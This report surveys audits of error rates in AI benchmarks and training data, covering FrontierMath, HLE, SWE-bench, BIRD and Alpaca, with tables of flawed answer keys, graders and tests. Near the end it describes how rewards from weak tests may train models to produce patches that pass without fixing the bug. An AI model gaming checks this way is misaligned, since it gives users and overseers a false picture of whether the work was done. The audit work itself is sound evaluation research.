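FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that take a specialist hours to solve, or days for the hardest. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, had expert mathematicians review every problem. A second review of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, reports known uncorrected errors in 2% of problems but assumes a rate of 10% to be cautious.

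Both figures were far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that the group believed most of the flags were valid. People then checked the results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), released on June 12, gives the outcome:

| Part of FrontierMath | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
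|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 42.7% |
| Tier 4 (research level) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38.0% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42.0% |

The 42% includes every problem that Epoch AI changed or dropped because of an error, so some of the errors may have been too small to affect a score. The earlier figure of about a third may be closer to the share of problems with a serious error in the question or answer key. Tier 4 had the lower overall error rate, but Epoch AI dropped 14% of its problems, compared with under 2% for the other tiers.

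The original reviewers were experts but missed most of the errors. If the second reviewers used roughly the same criterion as the 2026 audit, they caught about one error in eight. A reviewer can read a long solution and find it plausible without solving the problem independently, which could take days at this level.

Omni-MATH contains 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version called Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician read every problem statement twice, checking that it displayed properly, included all the information needed and had an answer that a grader could compare with the key. This led to edits in 647 statements (14.6%). Many of the edits repaired formatting, so 14.6% is not the rate of wrong answers.

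The mathematician also tagged 247 problems (5.6%) as unsuitable for ordinary grading, some with more than one tag. Of these, 115 required a proof, but the answer key held only a short phrase such as "Yes, proven", and 54 required an estimate, but the grader accepted only an exact match. There were 61 problems that had come with an image, which was often missing. The mathematician marked 25 problems for deletion, including duplicates and empty entries.

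One of the deleted problems is to find the smallest positive integer that does not appear in any problem statement at a particular 2023 contest. Solving it requires the contest papers. GPT-5 gave the right answer without them, which suggests that its training data included the contest material.

Ballon and colleagues came across wrong answer keys while studying the judge models, but did not check the keys systematically. Both Omni-Judge, the small model supplied with the benchmark, and GPT-5 mini graded GPT-5's answers to the 4,181 untagged problems. The judges disagreed on 338 answers, and mathematicians examined 100 of these. Eleven had a wrong or incomplete key and three had an ambiguous question. Since the mathematicians looked only at disputed answers, these counts do not give an error rate for the keys.

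One of the 11 asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The answer key lists four pairs, including (2, 1) and (3, 1), but (9, 2) also works because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every solution. GPT-5 mini marked this answer wrong because it had been instructed to treat the key as correct.

After Ballon and colleagues excluded the faulty items, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining sampled disagreements. It usually failed to recognize that two answers were equivalent, sometimes when they differed only in how far a fraction had been simplified. Extrapolating from the sample to all 338 disagreements implies that Omni-Judge misgraded about 280 of GPT-5's answers, or 6.7%, which is higher than the rate of wrong answer keys found in many audits.

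Both judges also penalized sensible replies to broken questions. For 28 of the 61 image problems, GPT-5 responded that it lacked the information to answer. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. On one estimation problem, GPT-5's estimate would have earned 18.44 of 20 points under the contest's own rules but got no credit.

### Why hard benchmarks contain more errors

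A benchmark stops being useful when models can answer nearly every question, so developers often keep only the questions that current models fail. This also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong.

Let e be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key, and f the share of sound questions that the models fail. If the models never match a wrong key, then among the questions the filter keeps,

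share with a wrong key = e / (e + (1 − e) × f)

If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong answer keys, e is 5%. If the models fail 10% of the 950 sound questions, the developer keeps those 95 and all 50 faulty ones. The error rate then rises from 5% in the submissions to about 34% in the benchmark.

As models improve, a larger share of the questions the filter keeps are wrong. With the same submissions, about 9.5% of the kept questions would be wrong if the models failed half the sound ones, and more than half would be wrong if the models failed only 5% of them. The true figures would be slightly lower because real models sometimes give the same wrong answer as the key.

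HLE used a filter of this kind. Contributors tried their questions on several leading models, and only questions the models failed went on to human review. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts reached that stage.

Human review can remove many faulty questions, but only if reviewers recognize them. If they caught half of the 50 wrong keys in the example and rejected no sound questions, 21% of the benchmark's answer keys would still be wrong. HLE's reviewers did not have to verify a full explanation if that would take more than five minutes, which is very little time for a question at the edge of someone's field. The incentives for writers did not help, because HLE offered co-authorship of the paper and $500,000 in prizes for accepted questions, and a question could get past the models because its writer had the wrong answer.

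*From Small to Large* (2026), an audit of a medical benchmark, examines how errors cluster among difficult items. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answer keys without knowing how 12 other models had responded. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined every flagged item, and the flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

| How the models had answered | Questions audited | Flags that stood | Share |
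|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 correct (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 13.5% |
| All 12 wrong | 107 | 65 | 60.7% |

The zero in the first row is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. Of the flagged questions in the middle group, 39 were ambiguous or flawed, 15 had a second answer that was equally defensible, four had plainly wrong keys and two had outdated keys. Clinicians had not yet reviewed the flags, and Claude may share some of the other models' mistakes, which would make the figure in the last row too high. Even so, the auditor's mistakes alone are unlikely to explain a gap between 0% and 61%.

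*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a similar pattern in VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs with ten human answers each. Three or fewer of the ten people gave the official answer on 13% of all questions and on 53% of the questions that every model failed. These are disagreement rates, and an unusual answer can still be right. But when only two of ten people gave the official answer, "dissecting worm", a model's answer of "examining specimen" is little evidence of a weakness in vision.

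### What correction does to scores and rankings

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* describes a review in which faculty and graduate researchers from each branch of physics corrected wrong solutions, repaired or excluded flawed benchmark questions and overruled mistaken grading. Most of the audited answers that had originally been marked wrong reflected faults in the benchmarks or the grading. After the review, GPT-5.6 Sol's average over four attempts on HLE's physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, and its score on CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed-matter theory, rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

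These gains combine the effects of better answer keys, better grading and a smaller set of questions, so they are not error rates. They do show that specialists could resolve many cases in a subject where HLE-Verified's teams had left most items uncertain.

Gains across all of HLE were smaller because most of its questions and answers did not change. The table gives the accuracy of seven models on the text-only items and on the subset whose question or answer the experts revised.

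| Model | All items, original | All items, corrected | Revised items, original | Revised items, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
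| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The models stayed in the same order, except that a tie was broken by less than a point. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most, and its gap to Gemini 3 Pro shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8.

Every model also scored at least slightly higher on the corrected items than on the benchmark as a whole. Many of these questions seem to have been only moderately difficult but looked harder because of their faults. Part of the gain could be artificial, however, because the repair teams could consult answers proposed by models, and a mistake shared by several models might have ended up in a new answer key.

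Wrong answer keys also make models look more overconfident than they are. On HLE, models report their confidence in each answer, and the calibration error measures how far that confidence departs from their accuracy. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 after correction.

Gema and colleagues report large changes in rank on MMLU after removing flawed questions, but these changes need careful interpretation. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th on a leaderboard of more than 50 models to joint first in a comparison of only ten. Among those same ten models, it rose from eighth to joint first. Only 43 of the 100 virology questions remained, and the ten models' scores of 86% to 93% correspond to between 37 and 40 correct answers, a difference of three questions between first and last place.

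In another of their examples, human sexuality, GPT-4's score fell from 91% on all questions to 43% on the sound ones, but this drop must have a different cause. Even if GPT-4 had matched the answer key on every flawed question, about 84% of the questions would have to be flawed to explain the drop, far more than in virology. Blocked or misread replies are a more likely explanation.

Removing all 125 questions flagged in the medical audit raised each model's score by two to three points but barely changed the rankings. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had been tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro, moved 0.3 points ahead of it, and no other models changed order. If a wrong answer key lowers every model's score by about the same amount, correcting it raises all the scores together and reorders only models that were already close.

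A faulty grader can favour some models over others. When Ballon and colleagues replaced Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini as the grader, keeping the same questions and answer keys, Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place among five models. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge had scored three of the models 6.7 to 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and the other two 2.3 and 3.9 points higher.

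Errors in FrontierMath affected a broader conclusion about what models could do. Epoch AI had earlier taken the roughly 30% of problems that seemed beyond current models, subtracted 10% for possible errors, and concluded that 20% of the benchmark was probably too hard for them. But 42% of the problems had errors, which could in principle have accounted for the whole 30%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a significant increase in measured mathematical ability with the release of the corrected version, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the lead.

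## Error rates in coding, database and agent tasks

A coding, database or agent task can have many correct solutions, so its makers supply a program that checks the result. The most thorough audits have found faults in 16% to 63% of these tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### How automatic checks fail

SWE-bench grades a model's code change with hidden tests. The programmers who fixed the reported problem wrote most of the tests for it. They were confirming their own fix and had no reason to allow for every other correct fix.

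In a text-to-SQL task, the model receives a question in plain language and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The grader runs this query and a reference query on the same database, and usually marks the answer correct only if the two results match exactly. In agent tasks, the grader often checks what the agent produced, such as a file or a program's output.

The get_annotation item in SWE-bench has a check so strict that it can reject correct work. The item comes from Pylint, a Python tool that can draw diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code stating what kind of value a variable holds. For a variable marked as text, the user wanted to see "a : String". The programmers' fix included a new function called get_annotation, and their test file begins by importing it. If a model fixes the diagrams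 without creating a function of that name, the import fails, none of the tests in that file run, and the grader records a failure.

Tests for agent tasks can also reject correct work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that fails a program with the right output because it lacks a final line break.

A test that covers too few cases accepts wrong code. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task is to pass a database password through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The programmers' fix converts the password to text first, but the hidden test uses the password "secret", which is already text. On the leaderboard, 25 submitted patches (code changes) skipped the conversion and passed, although they would fail on a password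 stored as a number.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, according to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for unclear instructions and for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 or reported another major problem. This process flagged unclear instructions in 38.3% of tasks and unfair tests in 61.1%, and it removed 68.3% of tasks overall.

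The 68.3% is a discard rate, and OpenAI acknowledges that the filter was probably too strict. If each developer wrongly flagged 10% of the sound tasks, independently of the others, the rule would discard 27% of them. About 540 tasks passed, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the removal of hard tasks doesn't fully explain the increase.

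In a study for Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that 5–10% of the 500 tasks were still invalid. They read 40 of the 85 tasks that all five of the best submissions had failed, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If that share holds for all 85, the invalid ones make up about 6% of the benchmark. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved gives 10%. Because the sample was small, the 35% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The estimate also assumes that the tasks most submissions solved have no faults.

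OpenAI found many more faulty tasks in February 2026. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found material faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The tests were too narrow in 49 of the faulty tasks and too wide in 26, and the remaining seven had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where faulty tests are probably overrepresented. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the engineers did not review the other 362.

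A model's success does not prove that a task is sound, since the model may have seen the solution in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named edit_only, which its description did not specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 tasks for strict tests. They gave each task's instructions and tests to two judge models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and flagged the task if both models judged that some reasonable fix would fail. They flagged 117 tasks (23.4%).

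Aggarwal and Hu also tried the judges on tasks that human reviewers had already classified. The judges caught 89% of the tasks with strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Correcting the 23.4% for both kinds of mistake barely changes it:

(23.4 − 4) / (89 − 4) ≈ 23%

The true rate is less certain than this suggests, because the classified tasks were clear cases and the judges may do worse on borderline ones.

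As a further check, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% now passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, since loosening any test lets more patches through. When Claude was required to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests passed. If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would solve 33 to 60 more tasks.

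### Thin tests in SWE-bench Verified

Yu and colleagues looked for the opposite fault, tests that accept incorrect code. They used a language model to write extra tests for code that the original tests had missed. The model next wrote plausible but faulty fixes that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them.

The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. In 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one patch that had passed now failed. UTBoost, an earlier method, had exposed such patches in only ten tasks, so the number of weak tests researchers find depends heavily on how thoroughly they search.

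New tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that the tests for 53 tasks required details of the original fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the figures above. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cautions that the number of rejected patches still depends on the corrected tests being right. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers the counts but still leaves 1,683 rejected patches and 206 affected tasks.

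Two of the researchers also read 100 rejected patches. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others.

With the stronger tests, the leading submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Overly strict tests had been lowering scores on the same benchmark, so the effects of weak and strict tests partly cancel in a model's average score, but both still cause wrong grades on individual tasks.

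### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. Its 731 public tasks require larger changes, cover several programming languages, and include a written list of requirements.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of these tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks (39.1% of the benchmark). OpenAI then put the 286 through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

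OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories. Two of them, overly strict tests and underspecified instructions, were called narrow and wide tests in its earlier audit. The other two were low-coverage tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, and misleading instructions, which point to the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.

OpenAI put the overall rate at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so any faults in those would raise the total. Low-coverage tests are especially easy to miss in an audit that relies on models' failures, because they let incorrect solutions pass. The engineers named low-coverage tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

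An independent reviewer had judged the benchmark more harshly the day after OpenAI recommended it. Working with Claude, the reviewer checked 100 randomly chosen tasks and found that the most common fault was tests that checked too little. One task requires that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Another task's tests wrongly treat the statement "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" as false.

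In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a revised version of the benchmark from Scale AI and Reflection AI. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, 66% in total. The table counts each task once, under the fault that its main correction addressed.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Share of 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 | 19.3% |
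| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | 2.1% |
| Instructions give away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 | 3.0% |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | 4.7% |
| Faulty grading program or environment | 228 | 19 | 33.8% |
| Other | 15 | 6 | 2.9% |

The 66% overstates how many tasks were likely to produce a wrong grade. Of the 228 repairs to grading or environments, 223 changed only task-specific grading files, for example to make the grader run the relevant tests instead of every test in the project. Some of these changes prevented crashes, but others may never have affected a result. The first four rows add up to 212 tasks, or 29%, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

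One of the repaired tasks comes from vuls, a program that scans computers for security flaws. The original instructions were to use the name of an application's folder when the application's own name was unreadable. Two of the AI systems that Dan and colleagues tested did so and returned "Sample.app", but the tests required "Sample". The revised instructions specify removing the ".app" ending.

After engineers repaired a flagged task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution tried to solve it from the new text alone. The repair counted as successful only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests, which is a stronger check than reading the instructions and judging them clear. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and other leading models solved the four that it failed.

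Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged strict tests in 35% of the 731 original tasks, but nobody has measured how often they wrongly flag sound tasks in this benchmark. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to score each task's tests from 0 to 100 and kept the tasks that scored at least 80. This filter removed 270 tasks (37%), but a different cutoff would have given a different rate.

### Databases

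The error rates for database questions are higher than the 42% for FrontierMath. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the 498 distinct questions in Mini-Dev, a subset of the popular text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD. BIRD's makers had selected them from a development set of 1,534.

A program based on OpenAI's o3 model checked each reference query by running further queries on the database, and flagged anything suspicious. Two researchers independently reviewed every flagged question, and the team of four settled disagreements. The team then looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases. Their total also includes 161 errors that a team at Arcwise had reported earlier.

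Errors were found in 263 of the 498 questions (52.8%), counting ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries. The most common problem, in 152 of the 263, was a query based on a misreading of the data or of how the database was organized. Ambiguity affected 78, and some questions had more than one fault.

One question asks which state special schools have the most students in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query uses a column that also counts kindergarten. Another asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and text sorting compares the first digits, so it puts 11 minutes before 2 minutes. Sorting the times as text made no difference with the original data, so a model's query with the same flaw would have passed. Jin and colleagues added an invented lap of just over 11 minutes to expose the mistake.

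They found an even higher rate in Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark with longer queries, where 76 of 121 questions (62.8%) had errors. In one question, the reference query swaps longitude and latitude. Only these 121 of the 547 questions had public reference queries, and the rate for the rest may be different.

Other audits of BIRD give lower figures. The 161 errors Arcwise reported are 32% of Mini-Dev, and *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports corrections to 412 of the 1,534 development questions, or 27%. Jin and colleagues corrected 48 of 100 questions drawn at random from the same development set. The margin of error on that sample is about ten percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 27% and 48%. The researchers probably differed in what they counted as an error or how thoroughly they searched. The rate in Jin and colleagues' sample is high even if we count only errors in the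 reference queries, 41 of which needed correction.

Jin and colleagues also retested 16 text-to-SQL systems on the 100 corrected questions. On average, 16.4 answers per system changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. A system called CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while another fell from second to eleventh. Some of these changes in rank may be noise, since 100 questions cannot reliably separate systems with similar scores. But some systems had also received credit for making the same mistakes as the annotators. One lost credit on two questions because it had made the same counting error as the original reference query.

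### Auto Benchmark Audit

Expert review takes too long to cover every benchmark. In May 2026 Wang and colleagues released Auto Benchmark Audit, which uses Claude Opus 4.7 to check a task's instructions, tests and reference solution for faults. A task meets the main criterion if most of five competent developers, given only the instructions, would write a solution that passes the tests. A fault is minor if a developer could overcome it with deliberate work, and major if no amount of expertise would supply the missing information.

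The audit covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. The rate of major faults was 13.2% in mathematics, 14.1% in coding and 20.6% in agent tasks, but over 40% in medicine and in AI safety. The result for Humanity's Last Exam was 137 of 500 sampled questions (27%), close to the roughly one quarter in which experts had found repairable faults.

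Reviewers checked 56 of the major faults, all from 12 prominent benchmarks. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%, but the audit may be less accurate on the other benchmarks. It reported major faults in 197 of 200 tasks in one safety benchmark and 115 of 116 in another. Rates that high could mean that one fault affects the whole benchmark, or that the auditor misunderstood how the benchmark works.

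The audit also misses many faults. Wang and colleagues compared its findings with repairs to Terminal-Bench 2, which tests how well agents use a computer's command line. The benchmark's maintainers had independently fixed 21 problems in the tasks. A version of the audit that also used records of agents' attempts fully identified 14 of them. The standard version, which uses only the task materials, found major faults in five of the 89 tasks. A separate maintenance audit, described in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), found defects in 28 tasks, or 31%.

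The results for SWE-bench Verified show how much the method and the criterion matter:

| Audit | What it counted | Share of the 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Major faults, from task materials alone | 4.2% |
| Brand and Denain | Unclear instructions or strict tests, extrapolated from 40 tasks | 5–10% |
| OpenAI | Material faults among 138 hard tasks | At least 16.4% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests that would reject a reasonable fix | 23.4% |
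| Yu and colleagues | Tests that accepted at least one patch judged wrong | 50.2% |

Wang and colleagues' 4.2% corresponds to 21 tasks. Even if all 21 are faulty, that is only about a quarter as many as OpenAI's engineers found. The last two rows describe opposite faults, but a task can have both, so adding the percentages would count some tasks twice.

### The same checks in training

Developers build and grade many tasks for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the same way they do benchmark tasks. Dan and colleagues note that training environments for coding agents use the same format as SWE-bench, which pairs a software project with a set of tests. In training, though, the grade becomes the model's reward.

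An overly strict test withholds the reward from correct work. If the Pylint task were in a training set, only attempts that created a function called get_annotation could earn a reward, so training would favor guessing or remembering that name over fixing the diagrams in some other way. A test that checks too little rewards incorrect work. In the Django task, a patch that fails on numeric passwords would earn the same reward as one that handles them.

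Tests that check too little can do more harm when a model trains on them repeatedly. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) observes that older program-repair tools had access to the tests and could produce patches that passed them without fixing the bug. Models evaluated on SWE-bench cannot see the tests, but a model trained with RLVR is rewarded based on test results after every attempt and can gradually learn which patches pass. Yu and colleagues suspect that rewards for passing tests already encourage the incomplete fixes they found.

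The error rates above come from benchmarks, and rates in training sets could be higher or lower. Researchers have corrected 600 of the 9,428 questions in BIRD's separate training set to study the effect on trained models. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro for Dan and colleagues spent about two hours per flagged task, so checking a training set of 10,000 tasks by hand would take about 20,000 hours. Auto Benchmark Audit costs around $0.60 per task, or $6,000 for the same number, but it would leave many of the faults in place.

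## What direct inspection of instruction-tuning data found

An instruction-tuning item has no separate answer key, so an inspector has to judge whether the request makes sense, includes the material it needs, and has an acceptable answer. People who checked the first model-written sets this way rejected nearly half the items. Most later inspections reported much lower error rates, but they used narrower criteria.

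### The first model-written sets

In December 2022 two research groups described ways to have a language model write instruction data with almost no human help. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They used the original GPT-3, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They showed it eight tasks at a time, six written by people and two it had generated, and it continued the list with new ones. It then wrote an input for each task that needed one, such as a review to classify, and an answer. This produced 52,445 tasks with 82,439 worked examples.

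One of the researchers read 200 of these examples, each from a different randomly chosen task. The task was valid in 92% of them, the input suited the task in 79%, and the answer was correct and acceptable in 58%. All three held in 54%, giving an error rate of 46%, plus or minus about seven percentage points. Tasks were equally likely to be chosen regardless of how many examples they had, so the rate among all 82,439 examples may be slightly different.

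In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) used a later OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, and started it with only 15 examples. They let the model vary its wording freely when it invented requests, but made it choose the most probable word at every step when it answered them, which they expected to be more accurate. The core dataset has 68,478 items.

Unnatural Instructions reports that 87 of 200 random items from its model-generated core dataset were incorrect, an error rate of 43.5%. Nine had an incomprehensible instruction, 35 had an input that didn't match the task, and 43 had a wrong answer. Excluding the first two groups leaves 156 items, of which the model answered 28% incorrectly. A model also rephrased the core's requests to expand the dataset to 240,670 items. The new versions kept the old answers, so a typical wrong answer appears three or four times in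 the full set.

One item is supposed to include a list of countries and their capitals, but it includes only the clue "This capital city is on two different continents." The recorded answer is Istanbul, Turkey. Honovich and colleagues marked the item as incorrect because the list was missing, but said the answer fit the clue well. The answer is also wrong, because Turkey's capital is Ankara. They may have missed this error because they were focused on the missing list.

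### Stanford's Alpaca data

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues announced *Alpaca*, an assistant that anyone could reproduce for less than $600. They trained Meta's LLaMA model on 52,000 items that text-davinci-003 wrote using a version of the Self-Instruct method. The data became popular, and volunteers soon began correcting them in a project called AlpacaDataCleaned, both by hand and with rules that searched for common faults.

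Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *DONKII*, examined what the volunteers had changed. They took 300 Alpaca items that no longer appeared in the cleaned set and paired each with the most similar item in that set. Without knowing which set either item came from, three of the researchers judged whether one item in each pair was clearly better because the other contained an error. They counted an error only if all three agreed after discussion, and they confirmed 146.

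| Fault | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 77 | Leftover placeholder text, or an answer that repeats the request |
| Needs images, web access or other tools | 29 | A summary of a newspaper article, given only its web address |
| Wrong fact or arithmetic | 14 | The mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 given as 6.4 |
| Other faults in the answer | 13 | Code for calculating an average when the request was for the average itself |
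| Missing or unclear information | 13 | A request to sort ten fruits into three unnamed categories |

The volunteers had already singled out the 300 items, so these counts don't give an error rate for Alpaca. They show that a volunteer's change to an item is weak evidence of an error. Even if every confirmed error came from the original data, the three researchers could not agree on a clear fault in about half of the items that the volunteers had altered or removed. More than half of the confirmed errors were noise, much of which a simple rule can find.

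A random sample gives a better idea of the whole dataset. For *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023), 17 professional language experts reviewed 6,000 random Alpaca items. They first set aside 1,088 as unsuitable for revision. About 454 of these had no usable input, such as a request to title an article when only a link was given, and about 71 needed images, video or sound. The experts then revised 2,301 of the remaining 4,912 items, or 46.8%.

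That figure is easy to mistake for an error rate. The experts had to improve each item until it scored at least 95 out of 100 on a scale that included warmth and richness of detail, so a correct but brief answer needed revision. The figure reflects a quality standard, much like the discard rate of AlpaGasus, a filter that kept only about 9,000 of Alpaca's items. The experts' main reasons for changing the answers were mostly unrelated to accuracy:

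| Main reason for the revision | Share of revised answers | Share of the 4,912 items |
|---|---|---|
| More depth, explanation or background | 43.7% | 20.5% |
| Better wording, relevance or logic | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| Layout or tone | 23.3% | 10.9% |
| Wrong facts, calculations or common sense | 6.7% | 3.1% |
| Safety and other reasons | 1.9% | 0.9% |

On a stricter count, I estimate from the same results that about 11% of the 6,000 items had errors. This count includes only wrong facts, wrong calculations, and requests that lacked an input or needed another medium. Including every rewrite for wording, relevance or logic would raise the estimate to about 21%.

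Both estimates could be too low. Each revision is counted only under its main reason, so an answer that the experts mostly expanded may also have contained a false statement. The experts also set aside about 300 items as too specialized, including a request for the chords of an E minor scale. Readers without the right training are least likely to notice mistakes in such items. Reviewing the 6,000 items, including the rewriting, took 129 person-days.

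### How a generator produces these errors

In the Self-Instruct method, a model invents a task and then answers it. Filters remove tasks that closely resemble earlier ones, answers that just repeat the input, and requests containing words such as "image" or "picture". None of these filters checks whether an answer is true.

Missing inputs arise because the model has to write something at every step. It may invent the task of summarizing an article, give a web address as the article, and then make up a summary. One Alpaca item has the request "Recognize the following bird's species" and the input "<Image of a bird>". The answer is "Western Great Egret", with a Latin name. A filter that searches only the requests for the word "image" would miss this item. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count such items as errors because developers use these data to train models that handle only text. They also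 count requests that leave out necessary information, since an assistant should ask for it instead of inventing it.

Arithmetic fails differently. The answer about the mean gives the result, 6.4, before adding up the numbers. The total, 34, is correct, but the answer then states that 34 / 5 is 6.4, when it is 6.8. A language model writes from left to right and cannot revise what it has already written, so if it gives a wrong result first, it can easily produce working that justifies it.

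The order in which a model writes inputs and labels can also skew the data without making any single item wrong. When GPT-3 wrote the input first for a task on detecting grammatical errors, it usually produced a grammatical sentence. Wang, Kordi and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 choose the label first in classification tasks, then write an input to match. This balances the labels better, but an item is wrong if its input doesn't fit its label.

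A low error rate may mean only that the inspectors did not count some kinds of error. *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a hand check of 100 Japanese items generated by a self-instruction method. Six violated the expected format, for example by answering a request to rewrite a phrase without rewriting it. The check did not cover factual accuracy, on the grounds that instruction data are meant to teach a model to follow instructions, not to supply it with facts.

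### Compliance in 4.2 million OpenOrca items

OpenOrca takes its requests from existing language tasks, which avoids one source of error. GPT-4 wrote about a million of the answers and GPT-3.5 about 3.2 million. *CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026) labelled all 4,233,923 items by whether the answer fulfils the request.

The judge was LongCat-2.0, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters. It judged every item in the dataset five times, once giving its most probable verdict and four times with some randomness. To check the judge, Glass labelled 450 items, 150 from each of three groups, without seeing its verdicts.

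| Verdict of the five passes | Items | Share of dataset | Non-compliant in human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All found compliance | 4,011,762 | 94.75% | 4 of 150 |
| Passes disagreed | 168,157 | 3.97% | 107 of 150 |
| All found non-compliance | 54,004 | 1.28% | 130 of 150 |

A second person labelled 150 of the same items and agreed with Glass on 96.7%. Both used instructions Glass wrote, so their agreement shows people can apply the definition consistently, but not that it is the best one.

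Each of the five passes flagged between 2.7% and 3.2% of the dataset, but more than half of the items flagged in any one pass went unflagged in at least one other. According to the human labels, 55% of the items flagged by only one pass were non-compliant, as were 92% of those flagged by four. Requiring all five passes to agree therefore produces a reliable list but leaves out many non-compliant items.

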